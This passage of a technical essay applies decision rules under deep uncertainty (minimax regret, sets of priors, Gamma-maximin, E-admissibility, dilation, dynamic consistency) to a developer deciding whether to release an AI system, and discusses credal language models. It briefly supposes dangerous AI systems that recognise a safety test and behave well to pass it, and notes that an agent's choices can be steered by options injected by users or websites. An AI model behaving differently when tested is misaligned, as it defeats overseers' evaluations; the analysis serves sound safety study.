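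No rule can satisfy all of these axioms, and a short proof uses only two or three states. Here (4, 0) denotes an act that yields 4 in the first state and 0 in the second.

1. By symmetry, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good. List the second state twice, and column duplication makes (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4) equally good.
2. Compare (0, 4, 4) with (3, 1, 4). Column linearity allows us to subtract 1 from both acts in the second state and 4 in the third, which leaves (0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0). By symmetry these are equally good, so the original pair is too.
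3. Compare (4, 0, 0) with (2, 0, 2). Subtracting 2 in the first state leaves (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are also equally good.
4. Row adjunction means that all these comparisons still hold when the acts are on one list, so (3, 1, 4) and (2, 0, 2) must be equally good. But (3, 1, 4) pays more in every state, which contradicts strict dominance.

Every rule of this kind violates at least one axiom, and people disagree about which to give up. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) treat row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as not important at all, and so prefer equal probabilities. This preference seems wrong for AI safety, because nobody has an agreed list of the ways in which a system might be sound or dangerous. Under equal probabilities, a developer could change the decision merely by describing some of those ways in more detail.

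### What Stoye added

Later work has looked for weaker axioms that minimax regret satisfies. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings several versions of the rule into one framework, including one in which the decision maker may randomise. Minimax regret satisfies a limited form of row adjunction, under which adding an act does not change the ranking of the others if the new act is not strictly the best in any state. It also satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which maximin violates. For example, if a coin toss replaces the developer's choice with some fixed outside act half the time, every regret is halved and the ranking stays the same.

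Stoye also uses menu dependence as evidence of what the decision maker believes. Someone who minimises expected regret under a single prior is maximising expected payoff, so an unchosen option never affects that person's choice. If an unchosen option does affect a regret minimiser's choice, that person must be considering more than one prior. On this view, the changes in the release table result from deep uncertainty and would disappear if the developer learned enough to settle on one probability.

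Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, credit Stoye with a general method of choosing between rules by working out the behaviour each one implies and picking the one whose implications seem most reasonable. Manski gives axioms less weight and regards theorems of this kind as ways of interpreting choices, not as advice to someone who has to make one. A planner making one decision from one list of options may never face a second list that reveals the inconsistency.

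That defence is fair for a regulator who considers a single application over several months. It is weaker for an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions and gets many of its options from users, websites or other agents. Anyone who can add an attractive but reckless option to the agent's list could change what it does, even if the agent would never take that option.

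## Sets of priors and robust Bayesian rules

Maximin and minimax regret ignore whatever the developer knows about the probability of danger, while a Bayes rule needs a single figure. Many developers couldn't defend 3% over 6%, but could defend a range of 1% to 10%. A *set of priors* represents this partial knowledge by including every probability distribution that the evidence allows. Statisticians call rules that use such a set *robust Bayesian*. They also call the set a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its limits and every weighted average of its members.

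The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of priors to a committee whose members each hold one exact prior. In this picture, a developer with a range of 1% to 10% believes that the probability of danger is below 1 in 5, because every member agrees. The developer has no view on whether it is above 1 in 24, the point where full release stops being the best act.

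Spreading belief evenly over the range would have a different effect. It amounts to using a single prior of 5.5%, because only the average of the range affects the expected payoffs.

### Where the set comes from

With two states, a set of priors is usually an interval for *p*, the probability of danger. One way to get the interval from data is to keep every value of *p* that fits the data reasonably well compared with the best-fitting value. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists this among the standard constructions. If ten comparable systems have all been sound, the developer could keep every *p* that makes this record at least a tenth as likely as the best-fitting value does. The interval then runs from 0 to 20.6%. Its upper limit would fall below 1/24 only after 55 sound systems in a row, whereas the Bayes forecast from the Jeffreys prior would do so after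 12.

A set of priors can also come from expert disagreement. Averaging the experts' priors into one can lose something they agree on. Suppose two experts both think that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 1/3 probability of failing and the other gives each 2/3. Under the averaged prior, each safeguard fails with probability 1/2 and both fail with probability 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. The averaged prior therefore treats the failures as dependent, which neither expert believes. Keeping both priors in the set avoids this, although making the set convex adds the averages back.

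A *contamination set* contains every prior that puts weight 1 − ε on a base prior the developer mostly trusts and weight ε on any other distribution. If the base prior gives danger a probability of *p*₀, the probability of danger across the set ranges from (1 − ε)*p*₀ to (1 − ε)*p*₀ + ε. A base prior of 2% with 10% contamination gives a range of 1.8% to 11.8%.

Another method includes every model within some distance of a reference model. With two states, the simplest distance is the difference between the two models' probabilities of danger, so a reference of 5% and a distance of five percentage points give a range of 0 to 10%. Statisticians often use relative entropy instead, which is infinite for any model that gives a positive probability to something the reference model rules out. If the reference model gives danger zero probability, so does every model within a finite distance of it.

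### Gamma-maximin and Gamma-minimax regret

Statisticians write Γ (gamma) for the set of priors. *Gamma-maximin* picks the act whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest:

max over *c* of { min over π in Γ of E_π[*w*(*c*, *s*)] }

*Gamma-minimax regret* picks the act whose highest expected regret is lowest:

min over *c* of { max over π in Γ of E_π[max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)] }

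Here E_π is the expected value under the prior π. Lim and Park point out that both rules become the ordinary Bayes rule if Γ contains only one prior. If Γ contains every possible prior, they become maximin and minimax regret.

If *p* lies between 1% and 10% in the release example, the expected payoffs and regrets have the following extremes.

| Act | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff | Highest expected regret |
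|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −10 | 89 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 46 | 58.6 | 44 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Both rules select restricted release, and randomising would not improve on it under either. Plain maximin, which ignores the range, would have led the developer to withhold the system and give up at least 46 in expectation.

Gamma-maximin uses only the upper limit of the range. Both kinds of release get worse as *p* rises, so their lowest expected payoffs occur at that limit, and the rule picks whichever act is best there. A developer with a range of 1% to 10% therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian who sets *p* at 10%. Gamma-minimax regret also uses the lower limit, because withholding has its highest regret there.

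For a contamination set, the lowest expected payoff of an act is (1 − ε) times its expected payoff under the base prior plus ε times its worst payoff. Gamma-maximin is therefore a compromise between a Bayes rule and maximin, where ε measures distrust of the prior. If the base prior is 2%, the rule selects full release only if ε is below 2.2%, restricted release for ε between 2.2% and 41.7%, and withholding above that.

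In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (2024), Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes measure regret by comparing an act with the best act for someone who knew the right probability, rather than the true state. On that measure, the highest regrets are 56 for full release, 30.4 for restricted release and 89 for withholding, so the choice in this example is still restricted release.

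### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Economists know Gamma-maximin as *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in the 1980s. The rule explains a common response to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse.

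If the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Gamma-maximin therefore recommends both popular choices, red and "blue or yellow". Some experiments suggest that this pattern of choices is less common than economists usually assume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

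In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The standard axiom requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when a third act might replace whichever one is chosen, with the same probability in either case. Their version requires this only when the third act has the same payoff in every state.

The weaker axiom allows hedging. Suppose *p* is between 30% and 70%, and compare a bet that pays 100 if the system is dangerous with one that pays 100 if it is sound. The lowest expected payoff of each bet is 30. A fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 50 in either state, so a follower of Gamma-maximin prefers the toss to both bets. The original axiom would forbid this preference.

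Under the axioms, the agent's preferences also determine a unique set of priors, but that set need not match the evidence. A developer who withholds a system may have evidence that danger is likely, or may be wary of unknown odds. A regulator who sees only the choices cannot tell which, just as it cannot separate probability from severity when inferring a single prior.

### E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance

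Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that the agent can rank every pair of acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley rejected that assumption. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi treated a set of priors as a settled state of belief, not as a failure to identify the one exact prior in the set. If the best act differs from one prior to another, there may be no best act overall.

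Three rules follow this approach, and each can leave several acts open.

- *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, keeps an act if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one prior in the set.
- *Maximality*, Walley's rule, keeps an act unless some other act has a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set.
- *Interval dominance* keeps an act unless some other act's lowest expected payoff is above its highest.

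If *p* can be anywhere between 1% and 10%, all three rules keep full release and restricted release as options and rule out withholding. Full release and restricted release are each best in part of that range, and restricted release is better than withholding at every value in it.

Walley's rule can be interpreted in terms of prices: an agent prefers one act to another if it would pay something to switch to it. The developer here would pay up to 46 to switch from withholding to restricted release, but nothing to switch from full to restricted release or the reverse. This does not mean the developer is indifferent between full and restricted release. If it were, adding 1 to the payoffs of full release would make the developer prefer full release. Even with that addition, full release would still be better at one end of the range and worse at the other.

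The three rules can give different answers. Troffaes (2018) shows this in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Range of expected payoffs | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
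| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance does not eliminate Bet 6, even though Bet 1 has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range, because it compares only each bet's overall range of expected payoffs, and these overlap. But it is faster than maximality. For 1,000 acts, it needs 2,000 expected-value bounds, while maximality needs 999,000. Troffaes therefore suggests using interval dominance to remove the worst acts before applying a stricter rule.

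Bet 5 is the Gamma-maximin choice, even though it isn't the best bet at any probability. It is also maximal, because no other bet has a higher expected payoff throughout the range. But choosing bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, more than bet 5 pays in either case. The small pilot in the release example is also maximal when *p* ranges from 1% to 60%, even though a coin toss between other options dominates it.

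Walley's maximality and Levi's E-admissibility keep the same acts if the agent may randomise, as Troffaes notes, so the choice between them matters only if randomising is unacceptable. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) propose an intermediate rule that lets the decision maker set how far a maximal act may fall short of E-admissibility.

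Whether the set is convex matters only for E-admissibility. If the set contains only the two experts' figures for *p*, 2% and 60%, full release and withholding are E-admissible, but restricted release is not, because neither expert would choose it. If the set also contains every value in between, restricted release becomes E-admissible. The other four rules give the same answer either way, because an expected value at an intermediate probability always lies between the values at the two ends.

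### Too narrow or too wide

The table compares three ranges, without randomising.

| Range for *p* | Gamma-maximin | Gamma-minimax regret | E-admissibility and maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | Full release | Full release | Full release | Full or restricted release |
| 1% to 10% | Restricted release | Restricted release | Full or restricted release | Full or restricted release |
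| 1% to 60% | Withhold | Restricted release | All three acts | All three acts |

With the narrowest range, four of the five rules require full release. If a better-informed figure would have been 10%, this is the same mistake that a developer certain of 2% would make. Using a range instead of a single figure protects against error only if the range includes the right answer, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows the right answer.

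The widest range includes both experts' figures and almost every other opinion, but the three rules that can return several acts no longer exclude any act. The Gamma rules still select the same acts as plain maximin and minimax regret, so using the range makes no difference to the result. This remains true if the developer may randomise. Gamma-minimax regret then selects the same mixed plan as plain minimax regret, because the least favourable prior of 3/7 lies inside the range. If the range runs all the way from 0 to 100%, updating each prior on a test result doesn't narrow the range.

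The two Gamma rules give different results for the widest range because Gamma-maximin depends only on the upper limit, while Gamma-minimax regret depends on both limits. Gamma-maximin switches from restricted release to withholding once the upper limit passes 3/7 (about 43%). Gamma-minimax regret switches only if the lower limit also rises, to 36% when the upper limit is 60%. Someone who wants to influence a Gamma-maximin developer therefore needs to argue only about the upper limit. They can argue for raising it by citing any scenario that nobody can rule out, and a developer who wants to release has a strong incentive to lower it.

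A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the method for setting the range before seeing the case, for instance by requiring the developer to include the estimates of named outside reviewers. It could also check how much the range would have to widen before the decision changed. In the release example, restricted release remains the Gamma-maximin choice for any upper limit between 1/24 and 3/7. Agreement that the upper limit lies between those values is a realistic aim, and it would support restricted release better than a precise estimate of 10% would.

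### When a rule leaves several acts open

Critics object that a rule that returns two or three acts hasn't made a decision. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls the result paralysis. Defenders answer that the evidence doesn't favour any of these acts over the others, so any reason for picking one would be invented. This is a good defence of the set of priors as a description of belief, but the developer still has to choose an act.

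A reply to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, suggests stating one probability along with notes on how easily it might change. This is simpler than using a set of priors, and the notes could help a developer judge when more research is worthwhile. But if the developer then maximises expected payoff, the notes don't affect which act it chooses.

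The philosopher Adam Elga used a series of choices to argue that rational people need exact probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a coin is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But each bet has an expected payoff of anywhere from −10 to 15, so maximality permits refusing each one, and Gamma-maximin requires it. Chandler replied that at least one rule for sets of priors satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and Elga later conceded that some rules do forbid refusing both bets. An agent that knows both offers are coming can also avoid the problem by comparing whole plans, since refusing both is worse than accepting both under every prior.

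A shortlist can also be a sign that the decision should go to a person or wait for more data. Weirich observes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information, so thinking harder about the same evidence may not narrow the range. It is easy to program an AI agent to defer to a person in such cases, and doing so seems sensible because the agent stops exactly when the evidence does not settle the choice.

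However, deferring is also an act with a payoff, so it belongs in the comparison. Suppose *p* is between 1% and 60%, and the developer could ask an outside team to establish with certainty whether the system is sound, which lowers the payoff by 5. The developer would then release fully if the system is sound and withhold it if not. Asking has a higher expected payoff than any of the three original acts under every prior in the range, so maximality permits only asking. If asking lowers the payoff by 20 instead, maximality also permits full release, which is better than asking when *p* is below 2%. Maximality doesn't favor asking over full release here, so a designer who wants an agent to defer in such cases has to add that instruction separately. Both Gamma rules would still choose asking.

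A shortlist can also contain too many acts for its recipient to consider. Nakharutai and colleagues propose rules that return at most *k* acts, chosen to limit the regret over the rejected ones. In one of their examples with five acts, the rule picks the fourth act if *k* is 1, but the first and second if *k* is 2, so allowing a longer list removes the original choice. In the release example with the widest range and *k* set to 2, the rule keeps full and restricted release and drops withholding, so the person reviewing the decision would never see the safest act. Anyone using such a cap for a safety decision should require the list to include the act with the best worst case.

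### Credal large language models

Machine-learning researchers have used sets of priors for years in classifiers that can return several labels instead of one. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply the idea to language models, which often give wrong answers confidently. They trained five *adapters* for each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter on a different random sample of the same data, with different settings, so differences between the adapters' outputs reflect choices that the data did not determine.

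Each of the five adapters gives every possible answer a probability, and the credal set contains these five distributions and all their weighted averages. An answer's lower probability is the smallest of its five probabilities, and its upper probability is the largest. The model commits to an answer only if it interval-dominates every alternative, meaning that its lower probability exceeds each alternative's upper probability. Otherwise, the model presents every answer that no other answer dominates.

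The rule can fail for trivial reasons when it is applied to the first word of an answer. In one example, the adapters disagreed about whether to begin with "special" or "Special". Their probabilities for the lower-case version ranged from 3% to 94%, and the rule left four possible openings. For open-ended questions, Manchingal and colleagues therefore have the model write out complete answers and group those that all five adapters judge to mean the same. In the example, all the answers fell into one group, with a lower probability of 77.6%, and the model correctly committed to it. The method also adds to every upper bound the probability of answers the model never wrote out, which makes the rule more cautious.

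On two multiple-choice tests, the models committed on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on roughly 90% to 98% of those. On CoQA, a test with open-ended questions about a passage, they committed on 31% to 48% and were right on 91% to 96% of those. Manchingal and colleagues then corrupted the passages so that they no longer supported the answers, and the models committed on 4% to 8% of the questions. Each comparison method had a confidence threshold, set so that it answered the same share of clean questions as the rule. An ordinary model with such a threshold still answered up to 16% of the corrupted ones.

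The models answered only 9, 9 and 19 of the 250 corrupted CoQA questions, and most of those answers were wrong (22% to 33% were correct). The rule detects disagreement between adapters, so it missed these errors, which all five adapters had made. The adapters share an underlying model, so anything it learned wrongly can persist in all of them. A set of priors drawn from a group of experts with the same training would have the same weakness.

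Much of the improvement comes simply from using five adapters. When Gemma answered the 80% of CoQA questions it was most confident about, the unmodified model was right 79.5% of the time. Averaging the five adapters raised this to 84.5%, and the credal method raised it to 85.0%. The credal method's advantage over averaging was larger with Qwen, at 82.5% against 79.0% for the best score based on the averaged adapters. On TriviaQA, averaging was slightly better for all three models when a passage was supplied.

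TriviaQA also gives an example of a set too wide to be useful. With the correct passage supplied, the models committed on only 1% to 6% of questions, largely because the adapters formatted their answers differently. The width depends on how many adapters the developer trains, since each new one can widen the set but never narrow it. In a trial with Llama, the share of questions on which the first word settled the answer fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five.

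The basic rule ignores how bad a mistake is. Manchingal and colleagues add a version that scores a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −κ and no answer as 0. If *L* is the lower probability that the answer is right, the lowest expected payoff of answering is *L* − κ(1 − *L*), so under Gamma-maximin the model should answer only if *L* is at least κ/(1 + κ). On CoQA, Llama answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5, and 16% with no errors when κ was 4. The basic rule made almost exactly the same choices as this version with κ set to 1, so in effect it assumes that a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. A choice between full release and withholding has a κ of 10, so full release would require a lower probability of at least 10/11 that the system is sound.

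Commitment also doesn't show that a request is safe, only that the adapters agree with one another. On 250 harmful prompts, the Gemma model committed 97% of the time, compared with 38% on harmless ones. It committed to refusals because safety training had taught every adapter to refuse, but the rate would have been just as high if they had all agreed to help.

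## Whether a plan survives the evidence

Before a safety test, a developer can use a decision rule to pick a plan with an act for each possible result. Once the result is in, the developer can apply the same rule again to the acts still open, and the answer may differ from the plan. A rule is *dynamically consistent* if the plan it selects before the evidence is always the one it selects afterwards. This matters for safety because a plan to withhold release after a flag gives no protection if the developer's rule favours release once the flag appears.

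### Why a single prior gives consistency

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives a short proof that a Bayesian with one prior is dynamically consistent. Let *y* be the test result and *L* the loss. The expected loss of a plan δ is an average over the results:

expected loss of δ = Σ_y *P*(*y*) × E[ *L*(*s*, δ(*y*)) | *y* ]

The term for a clean result depends only on what the developer does after a clean result, and the term for a flag only on what the developer does after a flag. The plan with the smallest total is therefore the one with the smallest term for each result, and that is exactly what a Bayesian minimises after seeing the result. (A result with zero probability adds nothing to the total, so the proof doesn't cover it.)

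If the prior probability of danger is 20%, the test comes back clean with probability 0.74. After a clean result, full release has an expected payoff of 70.3, against 56.2 for restricted release. After a flag, restricted release has an expected payoff of −36.9, so the developer withholds. The plan's expected payoff is therefore 0.74 × 70.3, or 52. Averaging over the two states instead of the two test results gives the same figure.

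Without the test, this developer could get at most 32, from restricted release. A Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, a result that the statistician I. J. Good popularized in the 1960s.

The proof fails when a plan is judged against a set of priors instead of a single prior. The plan's score is then its highest expected loss over the set, and the prior that gives the highest expected loss for the whole plan may not give the highest after a particular result.

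### Dilation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' theorem to each member separately, leaving out any that gave the evidence zero probability. The range of probabilities the set gives to an event can widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, though one would expect evidence to narrow it. Statisticians call this *dilation*. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when it occurs.

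*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) has an example with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads with an unknown probability *b*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the two coins match is

½ × *b* + ½ × (1 − *b*) = ½

whatever *b* is, so every prior in the set agrees on one half. Now someone looks at the first coin. If it landed heads, the coins match only if the second also lands heads, which has probability *b*. If it landed tails, the probability of a match is 1 − *b*. Either way, the set now runs from 0 to 1.

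Suppose two coins are tossed independently, one fair and one with an unknown bias that could take any value. An agent can bet that they match, winning 60 if they do and losing 40 if they don't. Before the agent sees either coin, the bet has an expected payoff of 10 under every prior. Once it sees the fair coin, the lowest expected payoff across the priors is −40, so an agent that follows Gamma-maximin refuses the bet and gets 0. An agent that foresees this would pay almost 10 to avoid seeing the coin.

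*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a more practical case. A doctor knows how common flu and tuberculosis are among patients and then learns a patient's address. The address may be related to the disease, but the doctor does not know how. Updating every prior that fits this knowledge leaves the doctor with no information about the disease. A developer could face the same problem. Suppose good records show that 5% of comparable systems are dangerous, and the developer runs a new test whose connection with danger nobody has measured. Before the result, restricted release is best, with an expected payoff of 53. After either result, the probability of danger could be anything, so Gamma-maximin requires withholding the system.

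Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the result gives the best worst-case expected payoff here, provided that the payoffs depend only on the state and that nothing is known about how the result and state are connected, so the set contains every possible connection. Many doctors do ignore the address. But with even partial knowledge of the connection, ignoring the result may no longer be best.

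The wider set arguably describes what the agent knows correctly. Once the first coin shows heads, "the coins match" means the same as "the second coin lands heads", and the agent never knew the probability of that. On this view, the mistake is applying a worst-case rule to the updated set, and Grünwald and Halpern report that Seidenfeld rejects minimax as the standard for such cases. Other writers question the updating. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that choosing an updating rule also means choosing an assumption about how the information reached the agent. In its example, a fair coin is tossed, a boxer fights a wrestler, and the agent learns only that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Updating every prior on this information makes the agent unsure even about the fair coin.

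Plans can also reverse without dilation. Suppose the developer's range for the probability of danger is 1% to 60%. A clean result from the original test changes it to 0.1% to 14.3%, and a flag changes it to 8.3% to 93.1%. Gamma-maximin stays consistent here because the highest prior is the worst one for both kinds of release after either result. Gamma-minimax regret is inconsistent. Its plan is to withhold after a flag, but if the developer reapplies the criterion once the flag appears, the choice becomes restricted release with probability 5/7. Reapplying it after a clean result always leads to restricted release, although the plan was to sometimes choose full release. Recalculating after each result raises the range's highest expected regret from 35.3 to 52.3.

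### The minimax-regret plan for the safety test

Plain minimax regret has the same problem, but worse. Suppose the plan is to withhold the system after a flag and, after a clean result, to release it fully with probability *x* and in restricted form otherwise. With the test's error rates, the expected regret is 46 − 36*x* if the system is sound and 8 + 92*x* if it is dangerous. Both equal 35.3 at *x* = 38/128, or 29.7%, and no other plan has a smaller maximum expected regret.

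If this developer were a Bayesian, they would update their prior once the test result is in, but minimax regret has no prior to update. Lim and Park explain that treating the rule as Gamma-minimax regret over the set of all possible priors doesn't help, because the test result leaves that set unchanged.

In the release example, a developer who recalculates would therefore choose restricted release with probability 5/7 whether the test gives a clean result or a flag. The largest expected regret then returns to 57.1, the same as without the test. A developer who recalculates but cannot randomise does even worse. The best plan without randomising is restricted release after a clean result and withholding after a flag, which has a largest regret of 46. But after a flag, a developer who recalculates chooses restricted release, and choosing it after either result has a largest regret of 80.

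Lim and Park prove that the original plan is supported if the developer updates the least favourable prior on the result by Bayes' theorem and then maximises expected payoff. The plan's act is then among the best, except possibly after results to which that prior gives zero probability. For the safety test, the least favourable prior is 28.1%. A flag raises it to 77.9%, so the developer should withhold. A clean result lowers it to exactly 1/24, where full and restricted release have the same expected payoff, so the developer can leave the choice between them to a random draw.

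Almost any other developer would object to following the plan after a clean result. A developer whose prior probability of danger is 10% would lower it to 1.2% after a clean result and would want to release fully every time. With a prior of 40%, the probability after a clean result is 6.9%, and the developer would never want full release.

The implied prior would also be a strange belief, since it falls from 42.9% to 28.1% as soon as the test becomes available. It would fall further, to 13.0%, if the test caught only half of the dangerous systems instead of 90%.

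Lim and Park propose a check based on their theorem. For each possible result, the decision maker works out what belief would justify the planned act, then asks whether a reasonable person could hold that belief after seeing the result. If not, the decision maker will be tempted to abandon the plan.

### Stoye's example

The check can go badly even with plenty of data. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derived minimax-regret rules for choosing between two treatments after a trial. If a fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment, the rule depends on an index:

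*I* = *N*₁(*ȳ*₁ − ½) − *N*₀(*ȳ*₀ − ½)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the numbers of patients on treatments 1 and 0, and *ȳ*₁ and *ȳ*₀ are the shares who recovered. The rule assigns everyone to treatment 1 if *I* is positive and to treatment 0 if *I* is negative. If *I* is zero, a coin toss decides.

Now suppose 1,000 patients received treatment 0 and 55% of them recovered, while 100 received treatment 1 and 99% recovered. The index is

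100 × 0.49 − 1,000 × 0.05 = 49 − 50 = −1

so the rule assigns treatment 0. Almost any doctor would choose treatment 1, whose success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points.

The index amounts to a majority vote. Each recovery on treatment 1 and each failure on treatment 0 counts as a vote for treatment 1, and every other outcome counts for treatment 0. Treatment 1 gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and treatment 0 gets 550 + 1 = 551. When a fair coin assigns the patients, each vote goes to treatment 1 with probability ½ + ½ × (difference in success rates), so the majority is a sensible guide to which treatment is better. But here treatment 0 has ten times as many patients, and its 550 recoveries alone outnumber all the votes for treatment 1.

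Lim and Park work out what someone would have to believe to agree with the rule. Picking the wrong treatment does little harm when the difference is tiny, and the trial nearly always reveals large differences, so with 1,100 patients the regret peaks at a difference of about 0.023. Every least favourable prior puts all its weight on differences of exactly that size, in one direction or the other. Updating can't move weight to a difference the prior excluded, so someone with this prior still believes after the trial that the treatments differ by 0.023. Under the prior in Stoye's own proof, the 549 to 551 vote leaves a 52% probability that treatment 0 is better. The observed difference of 0.44 is more than 20 standard errors away from any difference this person considers possible.

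This example is not an entirely fair test of the rule, because Stoye derived it for assignment by fair coin flips, and 1,100 flips would practically never produce a split of 1,000 to 100. Someone who chose that split deliberately should use a rule derived for it. Stoye also found that minimax-regret rules are often close to picking the treatment with the higher success rate, but differ in important ways in small samples and under certain designs.

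Less extreme splits do occur in real trials. Lim and Park looked for them in an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told half of the men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. This difference is significant at the 5% level on a standard test, but the minimax-regret rule would withhold the information, by 24 votes to 22. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups in which the rule withheld the information although a test at the 10% level favoured providing it. In other subgroups, the rule provided the information although the estimated effect was negative. They searched a large number of overlapping subgroups, so some of the significant differences are probably due to chance,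 but the disagreements show that the problem can arise without an extreme split.

The other example has no split. A government considers a policy after two independent studies of it elsewhere, each with a standard error of 1. The effect at home can differ from the true effect in the first study's population by at most 2, and from that in the second's by at most 1. The minimax-regret rule gives no weight to the first study and adopts the policy only if the second study's estimate is zero or more. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, although the first study alone suggests an effect at home of at least 1.04, even after allowing for a 95% margin of error and the full difference of 2. Under the least favourable priors, rejecting is right only if the effect at home is about −1.13, which would mean that the first study overshot the true effect in its population by more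 than four standard errors. A regulator with one large test of a system's general behaviour and one small test closer to deployment could face the same choice.

### Keeping to the plan

The simplest repair is for the developer to commit to the plan, so that they cannot change it after the result. The guarantee of 35.3 then holds, whatever the developer would later prefer. Lim and Park agree that choosing a plan in advance makes most sense for someone who can commit to it. But they also point out that a drug regulator with a published approval rule may still reject a drug that meets every condition in it.

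The drawback of commitment is that the agent has to follow the plan in cases like Stoye's. A developer who has published a 29.7% chance of full release would also have to make the random draw in front of people who are sure that one of the two releases is better. AI agents can commit more easily than people because designers can fix the plan in code. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents with sets of priors, has an update rule that works similarly to commitment by recording how well the plan would have done after the results that didn't occur.

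### Enlarging the set of priors

Another repair changes the beliefs. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that maxmin expected utility is dynamically consistent if the set of priors is *rectangular*, which lets Nature choose separately at each point, as in the robust planning problems described earlier. Here, any probabilities in the set for the two results can be combined with any updated belief after a clean result and any updated belief after a flag, even if the three come from different priors. Takashi Hayashi later extended the result to regret.

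In the coin example, a rectangular set lets the second coin's bias depend on how the first coin landed. The probability of a match can then be anything from 0 to 1 even before the agent sees the first coin, so it refuses the bet both before and after looking. This makes the agent consistent, but only because it now ignores the fact that a match had a probability of one half.

Enlarging the set has an odd effect in the release example too. With priors from 1% to 60%, the rectangular set combines the high probability of a flag under the 60% prior with the low probability of danger after a flag under the 1% prior. One member of the set implies that the test flags 45% of dangerous systems and 60% of sound ones. The developer has measured these rates as 90% and 10%, but would now be guarding against the possibility that the test flags sound systems more often than dangerous ones.

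Lim objects to this kind of enlargement and shows when it is harmless. In the problems Lim studies, every prior gives the same probabilities for the results, so averaging the updated sets over the results should give back the original set. The coin example fails this condition because the average of two ranges from 0 to 1 is also 0 to 1, and the original set contained only ½. Lim proves that the condition holds exactly when the decision maker has one precise prior for everything the data could reveal, is unsure only about what the data could never reveal, and has doubts about each case that are independent of the doubts about the others.

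A developer might have beliefs of this form if experience shows that 80% of systems pass the test, but some dangerous systems may recognise it and behave well. The developer can say only that between 0 and 15% of the systems that pass, and between 50% and 100% of those that fail, are dangerous. Gamma-maximin then selects restricted release after a pass and withholding after a failure, whether the developer applies it before or after seeing the result. Lim also proves that a more informative test is never worth less to someone with beliefs of this kind, so the developer has no reason to refuse free evidence. However, the developer has to defend the 80% figure. Contamination sets can have the required form, but the set of all priors within some relative entropy of a reference prior generally doesn't.

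### Regret over time

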